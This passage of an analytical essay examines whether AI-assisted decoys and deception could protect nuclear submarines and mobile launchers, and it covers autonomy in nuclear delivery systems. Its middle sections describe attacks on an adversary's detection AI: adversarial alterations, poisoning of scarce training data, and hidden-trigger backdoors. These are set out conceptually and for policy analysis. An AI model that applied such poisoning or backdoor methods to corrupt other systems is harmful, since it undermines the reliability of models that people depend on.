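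The models also made it harder to count destroyed launchers. A US diplomat told the newspaper that Russia had claimed to destroy more HIMARS launchers than the United States had sent. The claim may have been partly propaganda, but Russian commanders who mistook models for launchers would also have overestimated their success. American aircrews made similar mistakes when they hunted Iraq's Scud launchers in 1991.

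There is no reliable public count of how many decoys each side has used in Ukraine or what share of them the enemy attacked, so the false-flag rate in the submarine example can't be estimated from that war. Ryan and Singer (2025) note in *The Future of Deception in War* that only a handful of the tens of thousands of published reports on lessons from Ukraine examine deception.

Ryan and Singer describe how Ukrainian forces used deception in an attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. Before the attack, drones dropped loudspeakers behind the Russian lines. The speakers played recordings of Ukrainian voices to make it seem that soldiers were there. Armed ground robots then attacked somewhere else, with drones overhead, and took a section of trench without any Ukrainian soldier crossing the line. The case is relevant to submarines because the decoy was only a sound. But it had to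 fool soldiers in a trench for a short time, while a decoy for a missile submarine might have to work against several kinds of sensor for weeks.

Ukraine's aim also differed from that of a country trying to deter a nuclear attack. Ryan and Singer distinguish deception that increases an enemy's doubt from deception that makes the enemy confident of something false. A wooden rocket launcher is the second kind, and it works best if the enemy doesn't know that models exist. If the United States also kept its submarine decoys secret, they might save submarines during an attack but wouldn't discourage one. An attacker that mistook all the decoys for submarines might even think it had found the whole fleet. To deter an attack, the United States would have to reveal that it has convincing decoys but keep secret how many there are and how they differ from real submarines.

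Both sides in Ukraine also get many chances to learn. If Russia wastes ten missiles on wooden models this month, it can study the wreckage and aim better next month, whereas a country attempting a disarming strike would not get a second chance.

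## What could AI add to decoys of submarines and launchers?

In the 2019 exchange about AI and deterrence, Kallenborn suggested that the United States build underwater drones that mimic the signatures of its nuclear submarines, so that an attacker would have to find and strike the drones too. These "sub-sinks" could also carry sensors and weapons to help defend the real submarines. It is unclear whether anyone can build a drone that an enemy would mistake for a US missile submarine. Kallenborn also suggested a simpler option, acoustic emitters that mimic submarine sounds.

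### What a decoy has to imitate

Sound is the easiest trace to copy. Stefanick points out that a navy can record a real submarine and play the recording in a loop through an underwater loudspeaker. This takes almost no power, because the 120-decibel submarine in the earlier sonar example gives off about eight millionths of a watt of sound.

The drone's own noise is a bigger problem. If its motor is louder than the submarine it imitates, a listener will hear the motor as well as the recording. US missile submarines are probably the quietest nuclear submarines in the world, so they are the hardest to imitate. Russia and China have an easier task because most of their submarines are noisier.

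Any decoy is more convincing from farther away, because high-pitched sounds fade faster in seawater than low-pitched ones, and many of the details that would expose the decoy are high-pitched. Stefanick says this effect is useful in the shallow seas where Russia and China keep their missile submarines.

Active sonar is harder to fool because the echo depends on the size of the hull. A missile submarine is about 170 metres long, while Surrogat, a Russian decoy design, is about 17 metres long. When a sonar pulse hits a cylinder side-on, the strength of the echo is proportional to the radius times the square of the length. A decoy with a tenth of the submarine's length and width therefore returns an echo a thousand times weaker, a difference of 30 decibels.

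A decoy can send back an amplified copy of a sonar pulse, but a real echo is more complicated. If a submarine points straight at the sonar, the echo from its far end arrives about 0.23 seconds after the echo from its near end. Receivers in different places also get different echoes from the same hull, while a single loudspeaker sends much the same sound to all of them. Several loudspeakers on a long towed cable would be more convincing.

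A drone also contains far less steel than a submarine, so it distorts the Earth's magnetic field less. But the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so a decoy with a thousandth of the submarine's magnetism gives the same reading at 100 metres as the submarine does at 1,000. Stefanick argues that a more sensitive magnetic detector would be very easy to deceive if decoys could approximate a submarine's field. A single reading might well mislead an aircraft's crew, but they would learn more from a series of readings, because the nearby decoy's field rises and falls over a much shorter stretch of the flight.

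An attacker can also combine different kinds of sensor. According to TechRadar's *This company wants to stop underwater drones and even submarines*, Ultra Maritime paired a passive sonar array with an active sonar buoy at a US Navy exercise in 2026 to try to detect underwater drones. A decoy that sounds like a submarine but returns the echo of a 17-metre object would do badly against such a pair. A decoy with an 80 percent chance of passing each of three independent checks would pass all three only about half the time.

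The extra checks have drawbacks for the attacker. Active sonar reveals the attacker's position, and magnetic detectors have to come within about a kilometre of every contact. In the open ocean, the attacker may have only a faint sound to go on, at least until a ship or aircraft arrives.

### Behaving like a submarine for weeks

AI could improve how a decoy drone behaves, but it can do little about the drone's size or energy supply. A ten-minute recording played in a loop repeats 144 times a day, which detection software could easily identify. Generative AI could produce machinery noise that never repeats exactly and that changes with the decoy's speed and depth.

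Stefanick mentions two RAND researchers who suggested in 2019 that military deception would be AI's "killer app". He is more cautious. Because a plain recording already works fairly well, he expects generative AI to improve decoys without revolutionising them. That is a reasonable view of the sound. But a recording can't respond to events, and a decoy that has to last for weeks will meet situations that its designers did not foresee. AI might help with four tasks:

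- **Planning movements.** The US Navy has decades of records of its own patrols. Software trained on them could invent new routes with the same habits, such as moving slowly and avoiding busy shipping lanes.
- **Reacting to a follower.** A submarine's crew that suspected a pursuer would change course or try to slip away. A decoy that carried on regardless would look suspicious.
- **Adjusting the noise.** A storm can drown out a quiet submarine. The decoy's software would have to keep its sound faint enough to disappear in the same conditions.
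- **Coordinating many decoys.** If one sensor network picked up the same recording in two places, it would expose both decoys. Each decoy needs its own sound and its own route.

Submarine decoys can't coordinate by radio underwater, and sound messages might expose them. They could leave port with a shared plan, and each decoy's software could use it to estimate where the others should be. Reacting to a pursuer is harder because the decoy must first detect it. A small drone has no room for a submarine's large sonar, so a quiet pursuer might get close undetected.

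The Navy would have an advantage in training this software because it has plenty of recordings of its own submarines. It could keep improving a decoy until its own sonar crews could no longer tell it from a real submarine, though an enemy with different sensors might still be able to.

Realistic decoys also give information away. An enemy that recorded a decoy for weeks would learn what a US missile submarine sounds like, and one that captured a decoy could study its software. Capture is a realistic danger. The two American drones that Iran says it seized in September 2026 were an Anduril Dive-LD and a Remus 600, and O'Connor notes that Iran has copied captured weapons before. The Navy could reduce the risk by saving its best recordings and route-planning software for a crisis, but then it could not test them at sea for long.

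### From training targets to Surrogat

The US Navy already trains against small, torpedo-shaped targets that make submarine-like sounds and return artificial echoes. These targets need to work only for the length of an exercise, and the crews hunting them know they are not real submarines.

Surrogat began as a larger version of the same idea. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported in December 2016 that the Rubin Design Bureau, which designs Russian submarines, had a concept for a 40-tonne uncrewed training target. It would imitate nuclear and conventional submarines for 15 to 16 hours of exercises, towing cables to reproduce their acoustic and electromagnetic traces. It was planned to reach more than 24 knots (44 kilometres an hour) and dive to 600 metres. At 5 knots (9 kilometres an hour), it could travel about 600 nautical miles, which would take five days.

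In June 2020 Rubin's chief executive told TASS that the research was complete, and Rubin had passed the results to the defence ministry, according to DefenseMirror's *Russia Completes Study on Autonomous Submarine Simulator*. Two years later Rubin Design Bureau (2022) presented a concept called Surrogat-W, where the W stands for "wingman". With a range of up to 800 nautical miles, it would accompany a crewed submarine, imitate it and lure pursuers away. It would also take over jobs that could reveal the submarine's position, such as using active sonar and sending messages.

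There is little sign that Russia has built Surrogat. In 2024, Army Recognition's *Russia unveils autonomous underwater vehicule Surrogate-V* still illustrated the drone, under another spelling of its name, with an artist's impression. Морская наука и техника's *Здесь создается кибернетическая экосистема* (2025), a Russian magazine article about Rubin's underwater robots, does not mention it. Kallenborn wrote in 2019 that Russia was reportedly already developing drones that imitate nuclear submarines, but the design Rubin had publicly described by then was for a training target.

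Even a working Surrogat-W would run out of energy early in a patrol. At 5 knots, it would cover its 800-nautical-mile range in less than seven days, and an average US patrol lasts 77. Keeping 40 such decoys moving would take about six recharges a day, and during each one an enemy might see that the "submarine" is a drone. Rubin is designing an underwater docking station, Octavis, that could serve up to three drones, but in September 2025 it too was only a concept.

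The most detailed American proposal, Clark and Walton's 2023 Hudson Institute report *Fighting into the Bastions*, concerns attack submarines. It recommends placing small drones near enemy sonar arrays to jam or deceive them. Larger drones would take up room that the submarine needs for torpedoes, but small ones are slow, so the submarine would drop them off on its way in, and they would lie dormant until a set time or a sound signal. Clark and Walton thought the Navy could field this equipment within five years because most of the technology was mature or nearly so. They also expected a cultural obstacle, because submariners would have to learn "to use noise, rather than avoid it".

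Chinese military and technical writers have also discussed using drones to draw hunters away from missile submarines, according to a 2018 review that Stefanick cites. Bruce Jones of Brookings told O'Connor that the underwater drones China has displayed are for carrying torpedoes, special forces and supplies. O'Connor does not describe the American drones in the survey as decoys either. A British project in the news in November 2026 is meant to hunt submarines. The New Voice of Ukraine's *UK developing new maritime drone designed to hunt enemy submarines* (2026) describes an uncrewed vessel, based on a fishing boat, that Kongsberg Maritime is offering to the Royal Navy.

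| Decoy | Purpose | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| Training targets | Practice for sonar crews | In use |
| Surrogat (Russia) | Training target, later also an escort and decoy | Design |
| Small drones near enemy sonar (US) | Protecting attack submarines | Proposal from 2023 |
| Decoy drones (China) | Protecting missile submarines | Idea in technical writing |
| Kallenborn's "sub-sinks" (US) | Protecting missile submarines | Proposal from 2019 |

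Only the training targets are publicly known to have been used. No published trial shows a drone passing for a missile submarine for days while a navy tried to expose it. But a government would have good reason to keep such a trial secret, so unpublished trials may exist.

The closest thing to a published test is the Chinese simulation described earlier, in which releasing decoys rarely saved the submarine. But the submarine released them while it was already being pursued, which is much harder for it than when the hunters have to choose among scattered contacts.

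### Close to base and in the open ocean

Stefanick mainly argues that new underwater technology is more likely to protect missile submarines than to threaten them, for the next 20 years and beyond. The defender can interfere at every stage of the hunt, using the same sensors and drones as the attacker. Such equipment is easier to install and maintain near home, so he expects it to help defenders first.

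Decoys are well suited to waters that the defender controls. Every hour a hostile submarine spends investigating a decoy gives the defender's sensors another hour to detect that submarine. The defender can also recharge its decoys from shore and replace any that break down.

Jamming can also help by adding noise, so that the enemy's sensors detect less. In the earlier sonar example, 10 decibels of extra noise would cut the listener's range from 10 kilometres to about 3. A transmitter can also swamp a radar satellite with noise or insert false targets into its image, although Stefanick says that convincing false targets require very precise knowledge of the satellite's position. Lidar satellites may be easier to jam, because so little of their light returns from deep water that a fairly weak light at the surface could hide the real signal. But unlike a good decoy, jamming is often obvious,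 and an enemy may conclude that something nearby is worth hiding.

The argument is weaker for American decoys because US missile submarines patrol alone in the open ocean. According to Stefanick, how much false contacts slow a search depends on the number the searcher meets per hour multiplied by the hours it takes to investigate each one. If the product is much less than 1, they hardly slow the search.

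The table applies this rule to 40 decoys spread evenly over three areas. The searcher sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour, as in the earlier examples, and spends a day on each decoy it meets.

| Area | Size | Searching time between decoys | Increase in total search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ocean | 30 million km² | 156 days | 0.6% |
| Protected home waters | 3 million km² | 16 days | 6% |
| Within 200 km of a coastal base | 63,000 km² | 8 hours | About 300% |

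Forty decoys would make a search for submarines near Bangor or Kings Bay take about four times as long, but would barely delay one in the open ocean, where doubling the search time would take more than 6,000 decoys. In the open ocean, decoys are useful mainly against an attacker that can already detect submarines over large areas and has to decide which contacts are real.

No country is known to have that ability, so American decoys could do harm if the Navy used them too early. At present the enemy hears nothing, and a noisy decoy would give it somewhere to look. An escort like Surrogat-W is especially risky, because a hunter that recognises it can guess a submarine is nearby. The Navy could send decoys to areas its submarines avoid, but it would need enough of them to make those areas look like real patrol areas.

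A decoy exactly as quiet as a submarine would avoid most of this danger. An enemy could hear it only with sensors good enough to hear a real submarine, and in that case the Navy would want the decoy to attract attention. But building a drone that quiet is the hardest part, and a louder one would be more of a liability in peacetime.

Decoys also compete with submarines for money. Clark and Walton cite a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the Navy's next attack submarine will cost about $6.2 billion, three-quarters as much as a Columbia-class missile submarine, which puts a Columbia at roughly $8.3 billion. If a large decoy cost $50 million (an invented figure), the price of one Columbia would buy about 165 of them. But the decoys would be worth little until the enemy could detect submarines, while a Columbia carries about 90 warheads either way.

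The choice between decoys and another submarine is partly theoretical, because the shipyards are already behind schedule and more money would not quickly produce another submarine. The Navy could develop and test a few decoys now and buy the rest only if an enemy's sensors improved. Stefanick thinks the United States would see an ocean-wide surveillance network coming and have time to prepare decoys and jamming, but it might get no such warning if an enemy improved its software.

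### Decoy launchers on land

Decoys of truck-mounted missile launchers avoid most of these physical limits. They can be full size, use the same kind of truck as the real launcher and refuel at any depot. The United States would need them only if it put some of its ICBMs on trucks, but they could already help Russia and China.

Fetter and Sankaran say that the technologies that might expose mobile launchers could also help deceive an adversary in new ways. A wooden model like those in Ukraine may fool a drone pilot who sees it once, but it is less likely to fool an adversary whose satellites photograph it every day. Besides its SkySats, Planet has more than 150 smaller satellites that photograph the whole Earth daily at a resolution of 4 metres. A 20-metre truck covers only about five pixels in their pictures, too few to show what it is but perhaps enough to show that it hasn't moved for a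 month. Newer cameras that record many wavelengths, from infrared to ultraviolet, may also distinguish painted wood from painted steel.

A convincing decoy launcher therefore has to be made of the right materials and move like a real one, probably with escort vehicles. AI could plan the journeys so that real and decoy convoys follow the same patterns, and self-driving software could reduce the number of crews needed. But soldiers can drive decoy trucks, so AI is less important on land than underwater, where a decoy has to operate for weeks without a crew.

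## Can an adversary's detection AI be deceived directly?

A defender can also try to deceive the software that interprets an enemy's sensor data, so that it overlooks a real submarine or launcher or reports one that isn't there. The best-known advocate of this approach is Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, a think tank that does much of its research for the US armed forces. He wrote the 2019 "killer app" essay with his colleague Marjory Blumenthal and developed the argument in a 2023 book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*.

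### Geist's argument

In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that by about 2025 it would be possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. Herbert Lin of Stanford University recalls this prediction in *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), his review of Geist's book. Yet in 2026 the countries attacking Iran could not agree on how many launchers were left. Geist argues that such predictions keep failing for reasons that better computers won't remove.

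Lin finds two reasons in the book. First, some of the data may be wrong because a sensor is faulty or the enemy planted it. An analyst then needs a theory about which data to ignore, and more data of the same doubtful kind can't confirm that theory. Second, the computing needed to combine the data can grow faster than anyone can supply it.

In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) add that the hiding side has better data because it can measure its own forces, while the searcher has to rely on incomplete, noisy and possibly false recordings. They expect AI to produce "fog of war machines", software that plans decoys, fake radio traffic and the placement of real forces to make the enemy's picture less reliable.

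Geist and Blumenthal's main technical example is the generative adversarial network, in which one program produces fakes, another tries to detect them, and training against each other improves both. The method became famous for photographs of people who don't exist, but they say it could also produce the sensor signatures of military targets. It can also produce images that look like an ordinary room at first glance but contain no recognisable object. A military might use similar patterns to prevent the enemy's software and analysts from identifying what its sensors detect.

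Geist calls this "engineered multistability", which Karadeniz (2025), in a review also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes as a situation with several plausible explanations, none of which the enemy can quickly confirm or rule out. For example, a faint sound in the Pacific might be a submarine, a decoy or a fault in the microphone. This ambiguity deters an enemy in the same way as decoys that it knows about but can't identify.

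### Altered inputs

One way to mislead a detection program is to change what its sensors receive so that it misclassifies a real object. This can work because a classifier adds up many weak clues, and small changes to all of them can have a large combined effect.

Suppose a simple classifier examines 10,000 pixels and reports a launcher if the total score is above zero. Each pixel has a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and one image of a launcher scores 0.5. If someone changes every pixel by 1 percent of the brightness range in the direction that lowers the score, the total falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. The image now scores −0.5 and the classifier misses the launcher, although a person would hardly notice the change. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only 0.01.

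The deceiver usually doesn't have the enemy's classifier and must practise on a substitute. Models trained on similar pictures often give similar weight to the same clues, so a change designed for one may work on another, but usually less well. If the substitute's weights point the same way as the real ones for 55 percent of the pixels, the score in the example falls by 0.1, to 0.4. That drop is ten times the effect of random noise, but it isn't enough to hide the launcher. Hiding it would require a match on more than 75 percent of the pixels. Modern classifiers are far more complicated than this, but the deceiver has the same problem with them.

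The deceiver has to change the object itself, because it cannot adjust individual pixels in an enemy's photograph. The change has to work from different angles and distances and in different weather. In a satellite picture with half-metre resolution, a truck 20 metres long and 3 metres wide covers only about 240 pixels, so any pattern on it finer than half a metre disappears.

China's armed forces are teaching troops to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an enemy's AI misidentifies them, according to *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025). This training is evidence that the Chinese military takes the idea seriously, but not that the methods work. Maurin, who fought in Ukraine and now runs a company that makes decoys, has a commercial reason to be optimistic. Yet in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026),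 he calls the effect of deception on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result".

An adversary's detection AI is easier to deceive if it is a model that anyone can buy. Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases, according to *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026). The United States could test a disguise on the same models, but not on software that the Chinese navy had trained in secret on its own recordings.

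Altered inputs are much less useful to a submarine than to a truck. A truck is visible anyway, so it loses little by looking strange, but a submarine survives by being quiet and can change what a passive sonar picks up only by adding sound. If the added sound were as loud as the submarine itself, the total would rise by 3 decibels, which in the earlier sonar example doubles the area that each fixed sensor covers. The added sound would then have to fool the classifier more than half the time just to leave the submarine no worse off.

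### Corrupted training data

A defender can also interfere earlier, by getting false examples into the data used to train the enemy's software. This is called data poisoning. The enemy's sensors might record a decoy that the enemy then labels as a submarine, or the defender might breach the computers that store the data.

Scarce data makes a model easier to poison. Ten false recordings among 10,000 might have no effect. But if an adversary has only 20 recordings it believes are of US missile submarines, and ten are of decoys, half of the model's submarine examples are wrong. Geist and Blumenthal expect militaries to hide their real signals from collectors and to mix false features into those they can't hide.

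Poisoning can also produce a model that works normally except when a particular pattern appears. Its owner might test it thoroughly and find nothing wrong, because none of the tests contains the pattern.

An adversary's best protection is to confirm its training labels independently. If it follows a contact until it surfaces off Bangor, it knows the recording is of a real submarine, and a few dozen such recordings could be more useful than thousands of doubtful ones. It can also train a second model on data from a separate source and investigate cases where the two models disagree. Singer and Graham report that Chinese commanders are drilling their teams to notice when their own machines are wrong.

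### One false story on several sensors

An attacker can check one sensor against another, so a thorough deception has to present the same false object to every sensor. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) lists false signals and camouflage that works at several wavelengths among the ways to mislead an enemy about where forces are. It also raises the question of who is legally responsible if the enemy strikes the false location and civilians are there. This concern is greater for decoy launchers on land than for decoys in the open ocean.

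If the deception fools several sensors, combining their readings can make the attacker more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose an attacker faces 8 submarines and 40 decoys, so a contact chosen at random has a 17 percent chance of being a submarine. The attacker assumes that submarines pass each sensor's check 90 percent of the time and decoys 10 percent, so its software multiplies the odds that a contact is a submarine by nine for every check the contact passes. But the defender has improved its decoys, which now also pass 90 percent of the time, so the true chance stays at 17 percent however many checks the contact passes.

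| Checks passed | Software's estimate that the contact is a submarine | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 17% | 17% |
| One | 64% | 17% |
| Two | 94% | 17% |
| Three | 99% | 17% |

The table illustrates one of Geist and Blumenthal's central claims, that wrong assumptions produce wrong conclusions no matter how good the AI is. They add that some analysts consider the usual methods of combining sensor data unsound, so that even good data might lead to a wrong answer.

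A single sensor that the deceiver has overlooked can expose a decoy. Suppose a decoy has passed two checks, and the attacker then uses active sonar to measure the length of its hull. If decoys fail this test 99 percent of the time and submarines only 1 percent, a failure lowers the estimated probability that the object is a submarine from 94 to 14 percent. This is a serious weakness for decoy drones, which are much shorter than real submarines.

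### RAND on hiding and finding

In January 2026 RAND applied the idea to warfare as a whole. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) divided war into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. They considered how AI might change each one, and describe the result as a conceptual framework and a preliminary assessment.

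Heitzenrater and colleagues conclude that AI won't remove the fog of war and might thicken it, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. Deception software could direct swarms of decoys, move troops while satellites are out of view, generate fake radio traffic and sometimes reveal real forces to add to the confusion. Armies have usually left such work to a few talented amateurs. Software could plan it continuously, searching for the arrangement of available decoys that causes the most confusion. Heitzenrater and colleagues advise the US military to look for ways to use AI for deception.

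The study adds detail to Geist's thesis but isn't independent support for it, because Geist is one of its seven authors. It is also mainly about conventional war, in which an army can mix false vehicles and radios with hundreds of real ones. Several of its methods would do little for a missile submarine, which is already hidden from satellites and avoids transmitting.

### Is the puzzle too hard for any computer?

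The study also repeats Geist's argument from computer science that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard". No known method is guaranteed to solve every large case of such a problem in a reasonable time.

Suppose three sensors each report the same ten objects, and the attacker has to work out which reports describe the same object. There are 3.6 million ways to match the first list with the second, and about 13 trillion ways to match all three. Efficient methods can find the best match between two lists without trying every possibility, but no known efficient method always finds the best match among three or more.

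Lin calls the book required reading for strategic analysts, but he points out two limits to this argument. The mathematics concerns the worst case, which a commander may never face. Also, a program that can't find the best answer may quickly find one that is nearly as good if its designers made sound simplifying assumptions.

The ocean is probably closer to Lin's easier case. Two contacts 1,000 kilometres apart at the same moment can't be the same submarine, so the software can match contacts one area at a time. If three sensor networks each report 100 contacts, two in each of 50 areas, there are four possible ways to match the contacts in each area and 200 to check in total. The defender could make the matching harder by clustering decoys around a submarine, but the cluster would reveal its approximate location.

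Lin's second limit is less helpful to an attacker planning a disarming strike. A general who correctly locates 95 percent of the enemy's tanks has excellent information, but an attacker with a 95 percent chance of being right about each of eight submarines has only a 66 percent chance of being right about all of them.

For submarines, unreliable data is therefore the stronger of Geist's two reasons. A faster computer or a better method of matching contacts might overcome the complexity, but neither can recover information that the sensors never collected.

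### Finding out whether a deception worked

In January 2025 Maurin was in a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk where nobody knew who held a certain trench. Knowing that the Russians were listening, he radioed for help, pretending to be in the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's heat camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker with what appeared to be a prisoner and starting to check the position. The call had fooled the Russians, and the Ukrainians learned from their reaction that the trench was lost.

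The US Navy would seldom learn whether its deception had worked. If a Chinese sensor network showed no reaction to a submarine, the deception might have succeeded, but the network might also never have detected the submarine, or its operators might have found it and chosen not to react. Geist and Blumenthal acknowledge this difficulty, quoting the strategist Paul Bracken on deception: "it is hard to prove it will really work".

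Using a trick often would provide more evidence that it works but also give the enemy more chances to discover it. If the enemy has a 10 percent chance of noticing the trick in any month, the trick has a 28 percent chance of staying secret for a year and an 8 percent chance of staying secret for two. Once the enemy knows about it, its engineers can retrain their software on the examples they have collected, and Maurin notes that a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise a known fake. Saving the trick for a crisis would avoid early discovery but leave the trick untested.

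Russia's decoy drones show that a deception can be worthwhile even after the enemy knows about it. The Gerbera and Parodiya drones carry a lens that makes them look much like armed drones on radar. Maurin cites media reports that they have made up half of some swarms. A decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western missile that shoots it down costs at least several hundred thousand dollars. Ukraine responded partly by building interceptor drones for about $2,500, cheap enough to use on decoys too. An attacker hunting submarines has no equally cheap way to deal with a false contact in the middle of the Pacific.

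A deception that may not work can still be valuable for deterrence. In the earlier example of a breakthrough with a 50 percent chance of working, the attacker had a 46 percent chance of destroying all eight submarines. If the Navy has a deception with an independent 50 percent chance of defeating the whole method, the attacker's chance falls to 23 percent. Under the formula for a first-strike gamble, victory would then have to be worth about 3.3 times the damage from retaliation to justify a first strike, instead of 1.2 times.

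Deceiving an adversary's detection AI helps deter a first strike only if the adversary knows it might be deceived. Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, warns that AI may make leaders overconfident that a first strike would succeed. A leader whose software mistook decoys for real submarines would be even more confident.

### Does better AI help the deceiver or the detective?

Lin thinks Geist is right that a threatened country will adapt, and adds that it can test countermeasures in simulations of the attack. Karadeniz praises the originality of Geist's book but says that it covers regions such as South Asia and the Middle East only briefly, and contains no specific policies for arms control or crisis management.

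Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, contrasts Geist with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who think superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming strike. She concludes that AI's effect on deterrence will depend on the kinds of AI and deterrence involved and on the circumstances. Layton (2021), in *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, expects AI to be most useful in war to "find and fool". He considers it faster and better than people at finding things in clutter, but also easy to fool.

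Whether a decoy can deceive a detection AI depends partly on how much its signals differ from a submarine's. If the signals were identical, no detection system could tell the two apart, however intelligent, but repeated observation can expose even a small difference. The table gives the chance of identifying a contact correctly by going with the majority of many independent observations, when the contact is equally likely at the start to be a submarine or a decoy.

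| Number of observations | Each is right 60% of the time | Each is right 52% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 25 | 85% | 58% |
| 101 | 98% | 66% |
| 1,001 | Almost 100% | 90% |

Better AI helps the detective learn more from each observation, and it helps the deceiver reduce the difference between decoys and real targets. The deceiver should do well where software creates the signal, as with machinery noise or a patrol route, and badly where the difference is physical, as with the size of a hull. The detective benefits from time because observations accumulate, but observations of the same decoy often share the same error, so 1,001 of them may provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones.

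An adversary can also keep old sonar recordings and reanalyse them whenever its detection software improves. The results come too late to target the submarines in the recordings, but they may reveal a flaw that the decoys still have.

Recent wars don't show whether detection AI can be deceived directly. *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready* (Singer, 2025) cites Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers as a successful deception in an age of satellites and AI. But Ukraine hid its drones in ordinary trucks, and there is no sign that a detection program scanned the trucks and misclassified them.

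A better test would be a contest between two separate teams, one building the deception and the other the detection software. The deception team would have to fool models it had never seen, in new places and seasons, and the detection team could retrain its models after every round. The organisers would record how often the detection team was right and how confident it was when it was wrong.

Such a test would need many trials. If a deception succeeded in 29 out of 29 trials, the Navy could be about 95 percent confident that it works at least 90 percent of the time. The same confidence in a success rate of at least 99 percent would require 299 successes in a row. The Navy could run that many trials in simulation, but probably not at sea with real submarines. Even a perfect score would apply only to the software tested, which might differ from the enemy's.

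## Would more autonomous delivery systems make retaliation surer?

A weapon that survives a first strike still has to get past the enemy's defences. The share that succeed is called penetration. Suppose 200 weapons survive on US bombers and half get through, so 100 arrive. If better missiles and decoys raised penetration to 80 percent, the United States could lose another 75 weapons before launch and still deliver 100 with the remaining 125.

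If fewer than 100 weapons survived, however, even perfect penetration could not deliver 100. The gain from autonomy also depends on the enemy's defences. US ballistic missiles would meet few interceptors. Russia has about 68 around Moscow, fewer than the warheads on one US submarine. Bombers and cruise missiles face much denser air defences in Russia and China, so autonomy could help them most. But a surprise attack could destroy most of the bombers on the ground, so better penetration would help mainly if the Air Force had already dispersed them.

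### What software would control

Autonomy in nuclear delivery can mean three things:

- **Navigation and route planning.** The weapon finds its own way after launch. Ballistic missiles have always done this, using motion sensors and sometimes the stars.
- **The vehicle.** An aircraft or vessel carries nuclear weapons with nobody on board.
- **The launch decision.** Software, and not a person, decides to use the weapon.

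US policy rules out an autonomous launch decision. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons (Saalman 2026, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*). In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision. Saalman points out that China has not made clear what it means by human control, and that a 2025 Chinese policy paper again referred to "relevant weapon systems" without naming nuclear ones. The Trump administration published no posture review in 2025, which makes it harder to tell whether US policy is changing.

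US law is weaker than the policy. In the defence act for 2025, Congress declared, as a statement of policy rather than a ban, that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A bill introduced in 2023 would have barred federal spending on nuclear launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

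These commitments concern the decision, not the vehicle. An uncrewed bomber that waited for a presidential order would apparently comply with them.

### Cruise missiles and the decoys that fly with them

The B-52 attacks from a distance with nuclear cruise missiles, which fly low to stay below the radar horizon. A radar on a 20-metre mast can detect a missile flying at 50 metres only within about 48 kilometres, because the Earth's curvature hides it beyond that. Passing 50 kilometres to one side of a radar halfway along a 1,000-kilometre flight adds only about 5 kilometres.

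Avoiding a radar is therefore easy if the planners know where it is. But many air-defence radars are on trucks, and after a first strike the planners might have only old information about their locations. Software that detected an unexpected radar and chose a new route could make up for that. It would help less against radar aircraft, which fly high and can detect low-flying missiles from much further away.

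Decoys help by giving the defence too many targets. Suppose an air-defence system has time to shoot at 20 objects and destroys 80 percent of those it shoots at. If 20 cruise missiles arrive alone, about four get through. If 40 decoys that look the same on radar arrive with them, the system shoots at only a third of the missiles, and about 15 of the 20 missiles get through.

From 1960, B-52s carried a small jet-powered decoy called Quail that imitated the bomber on radar. In a 1972 Air Force test, radar operators correctly identified it in 21 of 23 attempts. Its modern counterpart, the Miniature Air-Launched Decoy, can imitate different aircraft, and one version also jams radars. AI could make such decoys manoeuvre as a crewed aircraft would when a radar locks on, and could coordinate a group so that each decoy behaves differently. Defenders can also use AI to look for small differences between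 decoys and real aircraft.

Larger uncrewed aircraft could also accompany the bombers. Saalman lists the XQ-58A Valkyrie and the X-62 VISTA, both of which AI pilots have flown, among uncrewed projects that could support nuclear-capable aircraft. An escort could carry jammers or decoys and fly ahead into the most dangerous airspace, while the nuclear weapons stayed on a crewed aircraft.

### Decoys released by ballistic missiles

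A long-range warhead spends most of its half-hour flight above the atmosphere. With no air to slow it, a balloon weighing a few kilograms follows the same path as a warhead weighing hundreds. A missile can release many balloons and put the real warhead inside one of them. When they fall back into the atmosphere, the air slows the empty balloons much more than the warhead, so the defender can tell them apart. Light decoys therefore work against interceptors that strike in space, but not against those that strike in the last minute or so of flight.

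Decoys also take up weight that could go to warheads. In 1982 Britain introduced Chevaline, a modified submarine missile with decoys meant to get past Moscow's defences. It carried two warheads instead of three, so the decoys were worthwhile only if they raised each warhead's chance of getting through by more than half.

Autonomy would add less to ballistic missile decoys than to cruise missiles. A ballistic missile releases its decoys within minutes, and a balloon cannot steer after release. AI could help engineers design balloons that wobble and cool like warheads. But US missiles face few interceptors, so better decoys would mainly matter if Russia or China built a large missile defence.

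### The B-21 and its crew

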